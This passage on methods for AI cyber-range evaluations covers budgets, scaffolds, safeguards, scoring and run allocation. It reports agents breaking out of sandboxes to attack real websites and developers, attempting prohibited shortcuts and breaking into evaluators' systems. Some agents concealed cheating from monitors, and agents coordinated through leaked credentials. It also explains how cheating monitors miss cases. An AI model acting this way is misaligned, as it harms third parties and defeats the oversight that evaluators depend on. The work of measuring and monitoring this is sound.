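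Now suppose that B's tokens cost a third as much as A's and that B gets through them twice as fast. A's tokens cost $1 per million, and A uses a million per hour. The comparison then depends on what the evaluator holds equal:

| What both agents get per run | A's tokens | B's tokens | A's completions | B's completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 10 million | 10 million | 8 | 2 |
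| $10 | 10 million | 30 million | 8 | 8 |
| 10 hours | 10 million | 20 million | 8 | 5 |

Tokens are easy to record, and token counts from past runs stay the same when a developer changes its prices. But the same number of tokens does not give two agents equal resources, because developers divide text into tokens in different ways and a token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model.

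Money is closer to what limits an attacker, although prices reflect business decisions and tend to fall. A comparison at equal cost should therefore give the date of its prices, and evaluators may have to recalculate it when prices change. In the joint study, a run capped at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, so almost anyone could afford a single attempt. Evaluators spend more because they repeat such runs across many tasks and models.

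Time matters when an attacker has to finish before a defender responds. It is the least stable of the three, because a busy server can slow a model down without changing its ability.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend tracking progress across models with equal token budgets over a wide range. This seems the best default, provided that evaluators also record cost and time so that others can redo the comparison. In the example, both agents reach eight completions once they have 30 million tokens, and beyond that point the choice of basis hardly matters. The dispute over which basis to use mostly concerns tests that stop while at least one agent is still improving.

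Irregular proposed another measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If runs cost $10 on average and 5% succeed, each success costs $200. With a larger cap, runs might cost $40 on average and succeed 30% of the time, which lowers the cost per success to about $133. If raising the cap again brings the average cost to $75 but the success rate only to 32%, the cost per success rises to about $234. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell and then rose in this way on their difficult tasks, and suggested that evaluators look for the lowest point. That point is a good guide to what an attack would cost, but a poorer guide to the most a model can do, because the model may need a much larger budget to solve some tasks for the first time.

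### Time limits, scaffolds and tools

Some evaluators set a time limit for each run. TerminalBench allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours depending on the task, and McFadyen and colleagues estimated that agents use about 1 million to 7.3 million tokens in that time. Time limits can also apply to single actions. In McFadyen and colleagues' own tests of software tasks, the scaffold stopped any command after 180 seconds and returned an error. On a cyber range, the same rule could interrupt a slow network scan, which would give an advantage to an agent that split the scan into smaller parts.

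Evaluators can also set how much private reasoning a model does. McFadyen and colleagues used high reasoning settings and allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per reply. The same model with the same total budget may score lower at the developer's default setting.

In the cyber data, agents also learned from the scaffold whether they had completed the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised scores by 25 percentage points when models received such feedback after each answer, and by 9 when they did not. Some feedback is realistic in a cyber test, since an attacker normally finds out whether a password works, but real systems do not always confirm that a stolen file is the right one.

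Differences in score are easier to attribute to the models if every model uses the same simple scaffold, as in the work by McFadyen and colleagues. But that scaffold may suit one developer's model better than another's, and either might do better with a specialized scaffold. An evaluator can instead adapt the scaffold to each model, but the scores then also depend on how much work went into each adaptation. A common scaffold is better for ranking models, while an adapted one is better for estimating the most that a particular model can do.

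The tools an agent is given can also affect its result. On The Last Ones, agents have the large collection of security software that comes with the Kali Linux operating system, plus some specialist programs. An agent with only a command line would have to find or write replacements, and might run out of tokens before it reached the part of the attack that the evaluators wanted to see.

### Internet access and monitoring after July 2026

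Until July 2026, AISI gave agents on its cyber ranges open access to the internet. A capable human attacker has this access, and agents needed it to download tools. Internet access can also raise a score for reasons other than skill, for instance if an agent finds a published solution. When agents misused their access in the July incident, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

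AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. By then it could resume most evaluation activity. The tighter internet controls mainly affect the ranges, because AISI was already using detailed network controls in its other evaluations.

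These changes make the tests safer but make new results harder to compare with old ones. An agent that would once have downloaded a program may now have to write its own, which uses tokens and may not work. Real-time monitoring can block actions that earlier agents could take. The new restrictions could also raise a score, because an agent that can't go onto the internet has more tokens left for the range. The list of changes isn't enough to determine whether scores would rise or fall overall.

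Suppose a new model completes a range in 6 of 10 runs under the new controls, and its predecessor completed it in 4 of 10 with open internet access. Even with enough runs to rule out chance, the difference could come from the model, the conditions or both. Rerunning the older model under the new controls would separate the two effects, if its developer still makes it available. Without that rerun, the two results belong on separate charts.

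Evaluators also have to check that the test actually ran under the conditions they describe. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports on an evaluation with Irregular in which models were told they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had given them access, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a weakness in a real website. According to OpenAI, the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. Anyone relying on the written test conditions would have misjudged both the model's opportunities and its behaviour.

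### Testing at maximum capability or as deployed

AISI also ran the July tests with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. These filters detect and block requests or replies that could help with an attack. Switching them off, along with using a large token budget and a good scaffold, is meant to show the most that a model can do.

The main argument for testing models without safeguards is that safeguards can fail. A user may find a way around a filter, someone may steal the model, or a developer's own staff may use a version without filters. A developer that knows only how the protected version performs can't tell how much damage such a failure would allow. Filters also change often, and a stricter filter can lower a model's score from one month to the next even if the underlying model is as capable as before.

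The argument for testing the product as deployed is that most people can only use that version. AISI noted that its July configuration did not reflect how developers offer these models to the public. A score from that configuration, quoted without the test conditions, overstates what an ordinary customer could do. Permissive testing also creates risks, as the July incident showed.

A low score with the safeguards on can also be misleading. If the agent refuses the evaluator's standard prompt, the result shows only that this prompt failed. A determined criminal would rephrase it, split the task into harmless-looking parts or try another account. Testing the agent as deployed is therefore informative about misuse only if the evaluators seriously try to get past the safeguards, which takes different skills and more time than running a range.

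The permissive configuration is better for comparing models' capabilities because it removes a source of variation unrelated to skill. To decide whether a product is safe to release, evaluators need to test both configurations on the same tasks with the same token budgets, since the difference between the results measures how much protection the safeguards provide. This distinction matters much less for open-weight models. Anyone can download and run them without the developer's filters, using their own scaffold and budget, so the permissive test is already close to the conditions in which an attacker would use them.

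## How a run is scored and which runs count

The transcript of one run on a cyber range can be hundreds of pages long, and evaluators have to reduce it to a few numbers. They can record whether the agent reached the final objective, how many steps or milestones it passed, or how much time and money it used. Different scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders. The ranking can also depend on how evaluators treat runs in which a server crashed, the agent refused to continue, or the agent broke the rules.

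### Two models with the same average

Imagine a range with 32 steps and two models that each have ten runs. Model A stops at step 22 every time. Model B completes the range five times and stops at step 12 the other five times. Both average 22 steps:

(5 × 32 + 5 × 12) / 10 = 22

Other scores separate them:

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 22 | 22 |
| Completion rate | 0% | 50% |
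| Best run | 22 steps | 32 steps |
| Worst run | 22 steps | 12 steps |
| Runs that pass a milestone at step 20 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Cost per completion, at $100 per run | no completions | $200 |

The completion rate shows how often an agent carries out the whole attack, and by that measure B is more dangerous. A milestone score matters if an attacker would settle for part of the attack. If there is a customer database at step 20, A reaches it in every run and B in only half, so A is the greater threat to it. The Last Ones has nine milestones, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

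Average steps are most useful while no model finishes, because the completion rate is then zero for all of them and can't show progress. Once some runs finish, the average can mislead. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, but most of that gap came from the three Mythos Preview runs that finished. Those three account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, and its other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

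The best run shows what a model can do at least once, but it tends to improve with the number of runs. A model that completes a range 10% of the time has a 41% chance of completing it at least once in five runs and an 88% chance in 20. AISI's chart for The Last Ones shades the area between each model's worst and best run. At 100 million tokens, the shading covers ten runs for Mythos Preview but five for some older models, so the older models had fewer chances of an unusually good run.

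Time to completion can also mislead, because only successful runs have one. Suppose one agent succeeds once in ten runs, after 2 hours, and another succeeds eight times in ten, after 5 hours on average. If every failed run lasts 10 hours, the first agent runs for 92 hours per success and the second for 7.5, although the first looks faster when only successes count.

Cost can also change a ranking. The Decoder reported that the security company XBOW found Mythos Preview detected vulnerabilities with unprecedented precision for the number of tokens it used. After an adjustment for estimated running costs, however, it was no longer the best model on XBOW's benchmarks. Giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

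Evaluators can also require a minimum success rate, as AISI does when it calculates time horizons at 80% success. By that standard, even the later version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, doesn't yet count as able to complete it. The standard is reasonable for a company that wants to rely on an agent to test its own security, but less suitable for judging the threat from an attacker, who may need only one success.

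### Success over repeated attempts

As with the ten short runs discussed earlier, the chance of at least one success in k independent runs, each with success probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.3 and k = 10, this is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

An agent that fails most of its runs would therefore almost certainly succeed at least once in ten runs. The 97% is the relevant figure for an attacker who loses nothing by failing, such as someone who attacks many poorly monitored companies and doesn't mind which one they breach, or someone who looks for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer.

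The calculation assumes that failures are due to chance, as they may be on identical copies of one range. Across real networks, they may instead be due to differences between targets. If an agent can always break into three networks in ten and never into the other seven, repeated attempts on one randomly chosen network still have only a 30% chance of success.

Detection also limits the value of retrying. A failed attempt may alert defenders, who can then remove the attacker and close the route. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt leads to detection, and assume that detection ends the attack. Each attempt can then end the attack in two ways: it succeeds, with probability p, or it fails and the defenders notice, with probability (1 − p)d. With no limit on attempts, the chance that success comes first is

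p / (p + (1 − p)d)

For p = 0.3, this is about 81% if defenders notice one failure in ten, 46% if they notice half, and 30% if they notice every one. AISI's ranges don't penalize agents for setting off alerts, so their results give an estimate of p but not d. The value of p might also be lower on a defended network, where an agent would have to work more cautiously.

### Runs whose status is disputed

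Some runs are neither clear successes nor clear failures, so the completion rate depends on how the evaluator counts them. Ten runs might include three legitimate completions, four ordinary failures, one completion by a prohibited shortcut, one refusal and one server crash. If the evaluator counts only the legitimate completions as successes and all other runs as failures, the completion rate is 3 in 10, or 30%. If the evaluator drops the shortcut, the refusal and the crash, it is 3 in 7, or 43%. If the evaluator counts the shortcut as a success and drops only the refusal and the crash, it is 4 in 8, or 50%.

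**Infrastructure failures.** A run that ends because a virtual machine failed to start is not evidence about the agent's ability, so evaluators should discard it and run a replacement. But agents sometimes break the machines they attack, and a crash that the agent caused counts as an ordinary failure. Discarding runs can also bias the results. A longer run is more likely to hit a fault, so if successful runs take longer than failed ones, evaluators will discard a larger share of successes than of failures.

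**Refusals.** In a test of the product as the public gets it, a refusal is a real failure to attack. In a test of maximum capability it is closer to missing data, and the evaluator should try another prompt. It is not always clear what counts as a refusal. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, investigated unexpectedly low scores on the Cybench tasks. They divided the runs into four groups:

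- no refusal
- partial refusal, where the agent objects but still makes meaningful progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without openly refusing
- critical refusal, where it persistently refuses and never tries

A later, expanded definition of indirect refusal includes agents that gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable. Such an agent may be unwilling or stuck. If an evaluator excludes refusals, counting these runs as refusals instead of failures raises the success rate even though the agent did nothing differently.

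**Unintended solutions and leaked answers.** Evaluators can accept a route that the range's designers overlooked if a real network could also have it, but they should record such successes separately. Runs with leaked answers are harder to score. An agent that comes across a published solution may have broken no rule, but the run doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded without it. Removing the leak and repeating the run is more informative than scoring the original run as a success or a failure.

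Dropping runs in which an agent took a prohibited shortcut inflates its success rate if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck. Suppose an agent succeeds honestly in three of ten runs, gets stuck in the other seven, and cheats in four of those seven. Without the four cheating runs, it has three successes in six, so its rate rises from 30% to 50%. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives the correct rate in this case, but the rate would be too low if the agent cheated on a task it could have solved honestly.

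### How often agents cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates how often agents attempt prohibited shortcuts in cyber tests. AISI tested five models on tasks with hidden flags, without prompting them to cheat. It counted an action as cheating if the action was an unintended route to the goal and either broke the task's rules or went outside its scope. The definition does not require an intent to deceive.

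All five models attempted to cheat. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) states that each had 475 runs, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
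| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, ten independent runs would include at least one cheating attempt about 74% of the time. Rates on ranges may differ because the tasks are much longer, but evaluators who run a range ten times should expect to deal with cheating.

AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. Five models are too few to establish this, but the three OpenAI models all cheated more often than the two Anthropic models, which is consistent with AISI's explanation.

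The table shows attempts to cheat, so it does not show how much cheating inflates scores. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in them. This assurance depends on the reviewers' ability to recognise cheating.

The rates come from an AI monitor that reads each run's reasoning and actions. AISI treats them as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases, but they are lower bounds only if the monitor misses more cases than it wrongly flags. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified.

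Asking the models whether they cheated is unreliable, because they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their private reasoning was often no more useful. Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, according to The Decoder, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cases.

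Evaluators also need to decide which category takes precedence when a run fits more than one, as one of AISI's cases shows. AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task, making it unsolvable, and the model tried to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. The run involved both an infrastructure failure and cheating. An evaluator who checks for infrastructure failures first would discard the run, while one who checks for cheating first would score it as a failure.

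### The effect on METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 50% success. The estimates differed only in how METR treated runs with cheating attempts. METR used a suite of software tasks, not a cyber range. The suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

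| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Transformer reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule. Either of the other rules would put GPT-5.6 Sol well ahead of Opus 4.6, unless that rule also greatly raised Opus 4.6's estimate.

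Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the resulting 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Both of the higher estimates also extrapolate well beyond the longest tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art.

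The highest and lowest estimates are still useful as limits. If the model had been unable to cheat, each disputed run would have either succeeded or failed, so the estimate would have fallen between those limits, statistical error aside. This is a good reason to publish both figures, even when the gap is as wide as it was here.

### How evaluators review transcripts

Evaluators have too many transcripts to read them all closely, so they use software to find the runs that need attention. Inspect Scout is an open-source tool that searches transcripts with programs called scanners. It can process thousands of transcripts in parallel, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*. Some scanners look for fixed phrases, such as an error message about a missing command. Others give a language model the transcript and a question. In one example from AISI's documentation, the question is whether a misconfigured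 environment prevented the agent from completing its task.

Dubois and colleagues first tried to find refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed many because models refused in such varied language. They then wrote a scanner that had a language model read the whole transcript and choose one of the four refusal categories. On 400 samples, it chose the same category as a human researcher 99% of the time. However, refusals are relatively easy to recognise. Deciding whether an agent's route into a machine was within the rules is harder, because it often requires knowledge of the range and its intended solution.

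CAISI therefore gave its reviewing models the intended solution when it searched for cheating. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models read each transcript and rate their confidence in any cheating they find from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases whose ratings averaged at least 5. Ratings of 8, 4 and 2 average 4.7, so CAISI would leave out a case that one reviewer was fairly sure about. A separate flag marks cases where cheating led directly to a successful solution. This distinction matters most for scores, because an agent can attempt a shortcut, fail, and then complete the task honestly.

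Dubois and colleagues warn that scanners built on language models sometimes start doing the task instead of grading it, report things that are not in the transcript, or overlook things in the middle of a long one. They may also favour outputs from models similar to themselves. In a comparison between developers, this could lead a scanner to judge one model's disputed runs more leniently than another's. Evaluators can check for this by having people label a sample of runs from each model without seeing the scanner's answers.

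The sample of runs to review should include runs that the scanner did not flag, and failures as well as successes. Evaluators have a more obvious reason to check a surprising success for cheating than an unremarkable failure for a broken tool. If they review only the successes, they will correct only the errors that raise a score.

Range transcripts are long, so a single label for a whole run may hide much of what happened. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI tool that divides a run into phases and shows them on a timeline with token use and events such as context compaction. The user defines the possible phases in advance for a whole family of evaluations, such as a cyber range. Reviewers can click from any label to the part of the transcript behind it. This could help them see whether model B's five failures at step 12 in the earlier example had the same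 cause.

The published demonstration of Transect covers one long run on an AI research task, not a cyber test. A language model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times and gave the same label every time for about 82% of them. Pilditch and colleagues stress that this consistency does not show that the labels are correct. The model can repeat a mistake all five times, so only a comparison with an independent standard, usually expert judgement, can show how often it is wrong.

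### Why exclusion rules should come first

Four yes-or-no decisions about reviewing runs, such as whether to drop refusals or accept unintended solutions, allow up to 16 versions of the same result. An evaluator who has already seen the scores may unintentionally favor the version that fits their expectations. For example, they may attribute a crash to bad luck if the model usually does well, but blame the agent if the model is weaker.

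Setting the rules before the runs begin prevents much of this. The rules should state how to treat each category, which category takes precedence when two apply, and when to replace a run. They should also specify the scanner, its instructions and its cut-off, since changing any of these can reclassify runs. Ideally, the people who settle disputed cases would not know which model produced the transcript, although the transcript's style may reveal the model.

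Evaluators cannot foresee every case. Dubois and colleagues expanded their definition of indirect refusal after seeing agents abandon tasks, and the new definition was probably better. Such a change is reasonable if the evaluator applies it to every model and publishes the results under both the old and new rules. If a range has only ten runs, the evaluator should also publish the number of runs in each disputed category, because reclassifying one run from failure to success raises the completion rate by ten percentage points.

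## How runs are allocated across models and ranges

AISI's July 2026 comparison of two cyber ranges consisted of 122 runs by seven models. AISI reports that 43 of these runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves 44 for the other five models, or about nine each. AISI's public summary does not name those five models, give the number of runs on each range, or explain why two models account for nearly two-thirds of the total. OpenAI (2026) reports that agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve one final flag, so scoring a run by that flag gives a single yes-or-no result.

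AISI may not have planned these counts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) dates the runs to 25–28 July, and on 28 July AISI terminated all the evaluation's runs because of the security incident. The imbalance may partly reflect the order in which runs were queued. Any runs that AISI cut off partway are censored, like runs that reach their token cap.

### Balanced and unbalanced designs

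In a balanced design, every combination of model and range gets the same number of runs. Seven models and two ranges make 14 combinations, so AISI could have given each eight runs and kept ten in reserve to replace runs lost to faults. Every model would then count equally in both ranges' averages, and a difference between the averages could not come from the mix of models.

An uneven mix can reverse the comparison. In this invented example, the new range is harder than the old one for both models, by 20 percentage points:

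| | Old range | New range |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's completion rate | 80% | 60% |
| Weak model's completion rate | 20% | 0% |
| Average with 10 runs of each model on each range | 50% | 30% |
| Average with 5 strong and 15 weak runs on the old range, 15 strong and 5 weak on the new | 35% | 45% |

In the last row the new range looks easier, only because the strong model did most of its runs there.

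Evaluators can avoid this error without a balanced design by calculating the difference between the ranges for each model and then averaging those differences, which gives 20 points here whatever the mix. Unequal totals such as AISI's therefore don't bias a comparison of the ranges, as long as every model has runs on both, but they make the estimated difference much more precise for some models than for others.

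There are good reasons to accept unequal numbers of runs across models. If a release decision depends on one model's result, an error in that result matters more than an error in the others. A model that always fails near the start of a range provides almost no information about the later stages, however often it runs. Some models are also slow, expensive, or available to the evaluator for only a few days.

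In its tests on The Last Ones, AISI compromised between the number of runs and their length. It gave Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten runs each, with up to 100 million tokens per run. For Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and five runs beyond that point. If the five long runs are among the 15, each of these three models could use at most 600 million tokens, compared with 1.5 billion if all 15 had continued. The additional short runs make the estimate at small budgets more precise, and stopping them early saves money. But the average can jump at 10 million tokens just because ten runs drop out, and AISI marks that point on its chart with a dashed line.

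Unequal numbers of runs are a problem when the evaluator kept testing until the results looked right. Suppose an evaluator stops testing a model as soon as it completes the range once, and reports one success divided by the number of runs. For a model that succeeds in 10% of runs, the reported rate would average about 26%, because a success on the first run ends the test and is reported as 100%. The evaluator can prevent this bias by fixing the number of runs in advance or by calculating the success rate with a method that accounts for the stopping rule.

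### What ten runs can resolve

Between the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, the completion rate on The Last Ones doubled, from 3 in 10 runs to 6 in 10. A confidence interval shows how much of that could be chance. It gives the underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the data, and a 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For small samples of passes and failures, a common choice is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96, its limits are

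(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 of 10 and about 31% to 83% for 6 of 10. These intervals overlap widely, but overlap alone does not show whether the two rates differ, so it is better to test the difference directly.

Fisher's exact test does this by calculating how the nine completions might have fallen among the 20 runs if the version made no difference. A gap of three or more, in either direction, would arise in about 37% of random arrangements (p ≈ 0.37). By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if this figure is below 5%. With the first version at 3 of 10, the later one would have needed 9 of 10 to meet that threshold, because 8 of 10 would have given about 7%.

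None of this shows that the two versions are equally good. Ten runs each are simply too few to tell. If the true rates were exactly 30% and 60%, Fisher's test would find a significant difference in only about 12% of such experiments. This percentage is the test's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach it, the approximate number of runs per model is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

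which comes to about 40 for rates of 30% and 60%. Fisher's test is stricter than this approximation assumes and would need nearly 50. For rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives about 385 runs per model. Nobody is likely to do that on a range where a single run can use 100 million tokens.

Average steps can sometimes separate models with fewer runs, because each run provides a number instead of a yes or no. Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6 over ten runs each on The Last Ones. Whether that gap could be chance depends on how much runs of the same model vary. If each model's runs had a standard deviation of 6 steps, the standard error of the gap (how far the estimate typically strays by chance) would be about 2.7 steps, and a gap of 6 would be fairly convincing. With a standard deviation of 10 steps, the standard error would be about 4.5, and the same gap could easily be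 chance. AISI's chart shows the best and worst runs but not the standard deviation, which would be more useful here.

Runs that all end the same way still leave considerable uncertainty. If a model completes a range in 12 of 12 runs, its true rate need not be 100%. The lower limit L of the exact two-sided 95% interval is the rate at which 12 straight completions would happen only 2.5% of the time:

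L¹² = 0.025, so L ≈ 0.74

By the same reasoning, a model that fails 12 out of 12 runs could have a true completion rate of up to 26%. The limit is 31% for 10 failures in 10 runs and 52% for 5 in 5. Five failed runs are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot complete a range.

These calculations also indicate what differences AISI's July exercise could have detected, assuming it split each model's runs evenly between the two ranges. Mythos 5 would have had 21 or 22 runs on each, enough for 80% power to detect a difference between true rates of about 30% on one range and 70% on the other. The exercise would probably have missed most smaller differences. For a model with four runs on each range, the difference would have been significant only if the model completed one range every time and the other never.

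Pooling the models makes the comparison more precise. With 61 runs on each range, the standard error of the average difference would be at most about 9 percentage points, so the exercise could have reliably detected an average gap of about 25 points. This would show whether the new range is harder overall, but not whether it is harder for each model.

### Runs that are not independent

All of these calculations assume that the results of different runs are independent once the model and range are known. In July this assumption failed in at least two ways.

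One problem was that some of the runs had a misconfigured task prompt. Such an error can lower the results of a whole group of runs, and more runs with the same prompt would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

The effect of the error also depends on which runs had it. A reader of Bruce Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) commented, citing AISI's technical report, that agents on the harder of the two ranges sometimes received the other range's instructions. If the reader is right, the error affected only the harder range and would have made it look even harder. AISI could remove this effect by replacing every run that had the wrong prompt, whatever its result.

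Some runs also directly influenced others through material that one agent left on GitHub during its unsanctioned actions. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control of Rogue Hacker AIs*, which draws on the technical report, reports that two Mythos agents and one GPT agent came across this material. They ended up in the same place because their runs were set up identically. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible.

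This kind of contact can raise or lower agents' success rates. The agent that had set up the shared resource proposed that the agents share any answers they found, which could have turned one success into several. But Obsolete quotes a Mythos agent that considered using up a shared request limit so that other agents would have no requests left when they needed them. Because the contact was between models from different developers, it also affects comparisons between models. If GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with the help of Mythos 5's work, that success would not be evidence of GPT-5.6 Sol's skill alone.

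The effect on completion rates was probably small. According to the same reader's comment on Schneier's post, Mythos 5 did not obtain the flag in any run with unsanctioned actions. Those actions may still have caused the runs to fail, since an agent that uses tokens on outside websites has fewer left for the range.

Statisticians express dependence as an effective sample size. If any two runs in a group of n have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical results, the group provides about as much information as

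n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Ten runs with a correlation of 0.2 are worth fewer than four independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces ten to about seven. Evaluators can rarely estimate ρ from ten runs, so they need to prevent dependence instead of correcting for it later. Agents should have no shared place to write to, and evaluators should run the models in random order. If one model does all its runs on Saturday and another on Monday, a configuration error introduced on Sunday will look like a difference between the models.

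### More runs or more ranges

Even perfectly independent runs on one range show only how a model performs there. To estimate how well it performs on ranges in general, evaluators have to allow for variation between ranges. Suppose that they test the model on R ranges with n runs on each. The variance of its average completion rate, which is the square of the standard error, is

Var = s²/R + v/(Rn)

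Here s² is the variance of the model's true completion rate across ranges, and v is the variance between runs on the same range. Adding runs per range reduces only the second term, while adding ranges reduces both.

Let s be 0.2, so that completion rates typically differ from their average by about 20 percentage points. Let v be 0.25, the largest value possible for a pass-or-fail result. Twenty runs can then give quite different precision:

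| Design | s²/R | v/(Rn) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ranges, 10 runs on each | 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.18 |
| 10 ranges, 2 runs on each | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.13 |
| 2 ranges, unlimited runs | 0.020 | 0 | 0.14 |

Twenty runs spread over ten ranges are better than any number of runs on two.

However, ranges cost far more to build than runs cost to execute. If adding a range costs K and a run costs c, the most efficient number of runs per range is

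n = √((v/s²) × (K/c))

With the same values of s and v, ten runs per range is the best number only if adding a range costs as much as 16 runs. If it costs as much as 1,000 runs, the best number is about 79. But evaluators can spread the cost of a range over all the models they will test on it. With 20 models, each model's share of that cost is equivalent to 50 runs, and the best number drops to about 18. On these assumptions, AISI's usual ten runs per model look somewhat low for an expensive range with a long life, and too high for one that is cheap to copy and vary.

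Adding ranges helps less when the aim is to compare two models. If both models attempt the same ranges, a range that is hard for both lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. The choice of ranges then affects the difference mainly because one model's advantage varies from range to range. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.1, two ranges with ten runs per model on each give a standard error of about 0.17 for the difference, and ten ranges with two runs per model on each give about 0.16. An evaluator who only wants to rank models could reasonably keep two good ranges and add more runs.

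The formula also assumes that the ranges are a random sample from a larger population, but AISI's designers chose theirs, a corporate network and an industrial one, to test different things. An average over the two is weak evidence about performance on a third kind of network, even if the calculated standard error is small.

AISI's narrow tasks are better suited to this type of analysis. In one comparison of open and closed models, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, or 350 runs per model. AISI shows the uncertainty in time horizons with a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws tasks at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws runs at random within each task and recalculates the time horizon. The spread of results over 1,000 repetitions reflects both the choice of tasks and chance variation between runs. With two ranges, the same procedure could draw only the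 first range twice, the second twice, or one of each, so the spread would be a poor guide to results on a third range.

### Allocating runs by cost

So far every run has cost the same. If models differ in price and consistency, evaluators get the most precise comparison for their money by making the number of runs for each model proportional to

σ / √c

where σ is the standard deviation of that model's results and c is the cost of one of its runs. This is a standard rule from survey sampling. A pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when the model succeeds half the time.

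Suppose that model A succeeds in 50% of runs at $25 each, and model B in 10% of runs at $100 each. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so the rule sets the ratio of A runs to B runs at 0.5/5 to 0.3/10, or 10 to 3. With $1,100, an evaluator can do 20 runs of A and six of B, and the standard error of the difference between their success rates is about 0.17. With equal numbers of runs, the same money buys eight of each, and the standard error is about 0.21.

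To use this rule, evaluators have to know the standard deviations before they start. They can guess them from earlier models or do a few trial runs, but trial runs can mislead badly. If B fails its first three runs, its observed standard deviation is zero, and the rule assigns it no more runs. A model with a 10% success rate fails three times in a row 73% of the time. Giving up on a model that sometimes succeeds is the worst error the rule could cause in a test of dangerous capabilities, so every model needs a minimum number of runs regardless of how the first few go.

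Updating the allocation as results arrive reduces guesswork. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) proposes a method for finding the best of several models, prompts or settings. It gives each candidate a score called a Gittins index, which is higher if the candidate has done well so far, has uncertain true performance or costs little to test. The evaluator tests the candidate with the highest index, updates its score and repeats. In replays of recorded answers to school mathematics, common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the method usually came closer than two existing methods to picking the best candidate for the same number of tests or the same cost.

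That work did not cover agents on cyber ranges, and its goal differs from that of most cyber evaluations. A method for finding the best candidate soon stops testing weak ones, but a government institute may need to know whether the second-best model completes a range in 5% or 25% of runs. The method could still be useful before the main test, for instance to choose between several prompts or scaffolds for one model.

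### Combining information across ranges

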